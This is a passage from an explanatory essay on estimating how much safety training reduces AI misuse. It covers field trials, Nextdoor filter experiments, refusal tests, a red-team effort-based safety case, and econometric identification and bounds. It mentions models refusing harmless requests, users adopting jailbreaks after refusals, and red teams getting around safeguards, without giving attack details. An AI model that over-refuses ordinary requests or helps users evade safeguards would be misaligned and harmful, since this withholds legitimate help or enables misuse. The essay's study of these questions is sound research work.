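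One reply is that a trial can add protection to the current standard instead of removing any, and the guidelines accept standard practice as a control condition. This is a good reply when the developer doesn't know whether the new version is better, since the extra training might teach people to use jailbreaks or make the model refuse harmless requests. If the developer already has strong evidence that the new version is better and could release it to everyone immediately, the reply is poor.

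The developer can also stop early if one group does much worse. The guidelines call for stopping rules set in advance, but their examples concern data quality and dropout, so this trial would need its own rule for harm. It would catch only large differences early. After a tenth of the conversations, the expected counts are 60 misuses in the control group and 48 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce.

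Finally, the trial can exclude severe harms by giving both groups the strictest available protection against harms such as child abuse material and help with biological weapons. This removes the worst risk, but the trial then provides no evidence about those harms. The remaining risk seems defensible for spam, but much less so for sexualised pictures of real people, where each of the 120 outputs could have a victim. None of these replies would justify removing existing safety training, so a trial can measure the effect of adding more training but not the effect of all the training a model has had.

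### Two trials on Nextdoor

Social networks have already run trials on this scale. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, where people join under their real names and addresses and talk to their neighbours.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported as hurtful or harmful and that its model predicted moderators would remove. Many people saw a comment before anyone reported it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid those scoring at least 0.70 out of 1 from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and the published averages imply a fall of about 70% for offensive comments.

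Neither filter significantly affected how often people visited or how much they read or wrote, including how much offensive content they wrote. The only exception was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments people saw in the second trial, which was 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it.

The results are more conclusive for visits than for offensive comments. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, that is about 7% of the average number of visits but roughly half the average number of offensive comments, because few people write them. The filter could have reduced offensive comments by a quarter without the trial detecting it.

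Subject to that caution, the trials suggest that a safeguard can greatly reduce exposure to harmful content without changing what people try to do. If safety training worked the same way, the number of harmful requests would stay the same and misuse would fall in proportion to the drop in the fulfilment rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are similar. A chatbot user who gets a refusal knows about it and doesn't get what they asked for, whereas a Nextdoor user whose comment was hidden from other people had still posted it and didn't know about the filter. Facebook's deletions are a closer parallel. These changed users' behaviour, while hiding comments had no significant effect, and Grüning and Katsaros think this is because only deletion came with a warning. They also cite a Twitter trial in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply made them write fewer such replies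 later.

Interventions that users can see don't always work. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. Many of the conversations were thoughtful, but the 893 participants' toxic behaviour did not change significantly over the next month. Persuasion also differs from refusal. Someone who insults a neighbour may only want to vent, while a fraudster needs a usable email and so has good reason to rephrase a refused request or try another model.

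### What refusal tests identify

Running the same harmful prompts through two versions of a model with filters off is also an experiment, and it is tightly controlled because only the model differs. It identifies the effect of training on the fulfilment rate for those prompts.

Suppose training cuts the share of requests that a model fulfils from 10% to 2% for plain requests and from 60% to 55% for jailbreaks. On a test with equal numbers of each, the share fulfilled falls from 35% to 28.5%, or by about a fifth. If 90% of real requests are plain, the share fulfilled falls from 15% to 7.3%, or by about half. But if refused users learn jailbreaks until these make up 40% of requests, the share fulfilled rises to 23.2%.

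A developer can correct for an unrepresentative mix of prompts by weighting them to match a sample of real requests, but this doesn't account for how people adapt, give up or go to another developer after a refusal.

### A safety case based on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, links test results to harm through assumptions about effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

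The developer first pays a red team to get around the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long the team takes and adds time for the account bans they would have faced. Experts then estimate how many people attempt the crime each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success causes.

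Let *Q* be the number of requests a person makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) the extra days needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The model assumes that

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

Safeguards therefore reduce harm only by making misuse take longer than people are willing to spend on it. Expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success, given how long people persist.

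In an invented example, 300 requests give someone a 20% chance of success, and fewer give none. At 10 requests a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards. The red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If half of those who try would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the average chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. With 20 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, expected annual harm falls from $20 million to $4 million. If people would have caused $2 million of harm a year without an assistant, the assistant's contribution falls from $18 million to $2 million.

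That result depends heavily on the share of attempters who would persist for 90 days, which the red team can't measure. If a quarter would, the assistant's contribution with safeguards is $8 million, four times as much. The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, so it leaves out most of the adaptation that a field trial would capture. The baseline with no assistant would have to include other developers' models, or the calculation would ignore displacement to them.

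Clymer and co-authors acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. They describe the result as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It estimates the effect of all safeguards together, but a developer could isolate the effect of safety training by having red teams attack two versions of an AI model that differ only in safety training, with the same filters on both, and comparing the results.

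### When misuse becomes unusually variable

Researchers with only observational data can sometimes use a change in variance between periods, called heteroskedasticity, instead of an instrument. Rigobon developed this method in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity* (2003), and in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016) he traces the intuition to the 1928 appendix in which Philip Wright introduced instruments.

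Take the two equations for misuse and safety effort, leaving out the instrument and, for now, deployment pressure:

*M* = −*bS* + *u*

*S* = *fM* + *v*

The variances of *S* and *M* and their covariance give three equations in four unknowns: *b*, *f* and the variances of *u* and *v*. If misuse becomes more erratic for a while because crazes and jailbreaks come and go, the new period adds three equations but only two unknowns, the new variances of *u* and *v*, for a total of six equations in six unknowns.

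In this example, *b* is 0.5 and *f* is 1, and only *u* becomes more variable.

| | Calm period | Erratic period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effort | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Variance of misuse | 1.25 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Covariance | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Plain regression slope | +0.25 | +0.75 | |

The additional shocks to misuse move effort by *f* times as much as they move misuse, so dividing the change in the covariance by the change in the variance of misuse gives *f* = 4/4 = 1. The researcher can then calculate *v* = *S* − *fM* for every row. Since *v* shifts effort and is unrelated to *u*, it can serve as the missing instrument:

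cov(*v*, *M*)/cov(*v*, *S*) = (0.5 − 1.25)/(2 − 0.5) = −0.5

which is the true effect.

The method requires *b* and *f* to stay the same in both periods and *u* and *v* to be uncorrelated. Here, deployment pressure violates the second assumption, which Rigobon calls "quite uncontroversial", because pressure raises misuse and lowers effort. Suppose pressure has the same variance as *v* in both periods, and each unit of pressure raises misuse by 1 and lowers effort by 0.5. The method still gives the right *f*, but the calculated *v* includes pressure, and the estimated effect of training is −1.5, three times the true effect.

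More periods can solve this if pressure contributes the same covariance in every period. That covariance is one more unknown, and three periods with different variances give nine equations in nine unknowns. But if pressure also changes from period to period, each new period adds three unknowns and three equations, so there are always fewer equations than unknowns. The Grok surge followed months in which xAI had pushed for more users, so misuse and pressure may well change together.

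The coefficients may not be stable either. During a scandal, a developer may respond more strongly to each additional misuse than it did before. Rigobon knows of no satisfactory way to both estimate the coefficients and test whether they changed.

*Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity* (Lewis, 2018) shows that even if both assumptions hold, identification is weak when the variances change little or nearly in proportion. If the variances of *u* and *v* both double, so do all three observed numbers, and the second period adds no information. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian warn that such methods need stronger assumptions about the shocks than standard methods do, and recommend testing those assumptions. A two-week craze would leave little data for such tests, and a developer might not retrain its model during it.

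### Bounds on the effect

A researcher who can't justify a single estimate may still be able to rule out some values. *Is it a Demand Curve, or is it a Supply Curve?* (Leamer, 1981) does this for supply and demand using only the signs of the two slopes and the assumption that the shocks are uncorrelated. *Import Demand Elasticities Based on Quantity Data* (Ferguson and Smith, 2019) applies the result to American imports.

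For safety training, the sign restrictions are that training doesn't increase misuse and that developers don't respond to misuse by training less. If effort and misuse move in opposite directions in the data, *b* then lies between two numbers, ignoring their minus signs:

cov(*S*, *M*)/var(*S*) and var(*M*)/cov(*S*, *M*)

The first is the slope from regressing misuse on effort. The second comes from regressing effort on misuse and inverting the slope.

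For the hurried developers in the two-equation model, the true value of *b* is 0.5. If deployment pressure never varied, the bounds would be 0.39 and 1.88, which contain that value. Because pressure does vary, the bounds are 0.82 and 1.48, both too high. For the responsive developers, effort and misuse rise together, so the data put no upper limit on *b*.

Pressure doesn't invalidate the upper bound, though. From the misuse equation,

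var(*M*) + *b* cov(*S*, *M*) = cov(*M*, *gD* + *u*)

The right side is positive because pressure and the other unobserved causes all raise misuse. So when the covariance of *S* and *M* is negative, *b* can't exceed the second number. A researcher studying the hurried developers could still conclude that a unit of training prevents at most 1.48 misuses, but couldn't conclude that it prevents any.

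The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that don't require a linear model. Suppose developers give extra safety training to 60 of 100 model releases, and 18 of those 60 have high misuse. Of the other 40, 16 have high misuse. If all 100 had received the training, between 18 and 58 would have had high misuse, since nobody knows how the other 40 would have turned out. If none had received it, the number would have been between 16 and 76. The effect of giving every release the extra training instead of none is therefore between 58 fewer and 42 more releases with high misuse. Further assumptions narrow this range.

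| Assumption | Change in releases with high misuse |
|---|---|
| None | −58 to +42 |
| Training never increases misuse | −58 to 0 |
| Also, the trained releases were at least as prone to misuse | −58 to −10 |
| Instead, the untrained releases were at least as prone to misuse | −10 to 0 |

The assumption in the third row is plausible if developers add training because they see misuse. Under this assumption, at least 40% of the 60 trained releases would have had high misuse without training, because 40% of the 40 untrained releases did. Similarly, at most 30% of the untrained releases would have had high misuse with training, because 30% of the trained releases did. So at most 30 of the 100 releases would have high misuse if developers trained them all, and at least 40 would if they trained none.

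Deployment pressure reverses this reasoning, because a developer in a hurry may both skip the training and open its model to more people who want to abuse it. The same 100 releases therefore imply that training prevents at least 10 cases of high misuse if developers skip it mainly when they see little misuse, and at most 10 if they skip it mainly when they are in a hurry.
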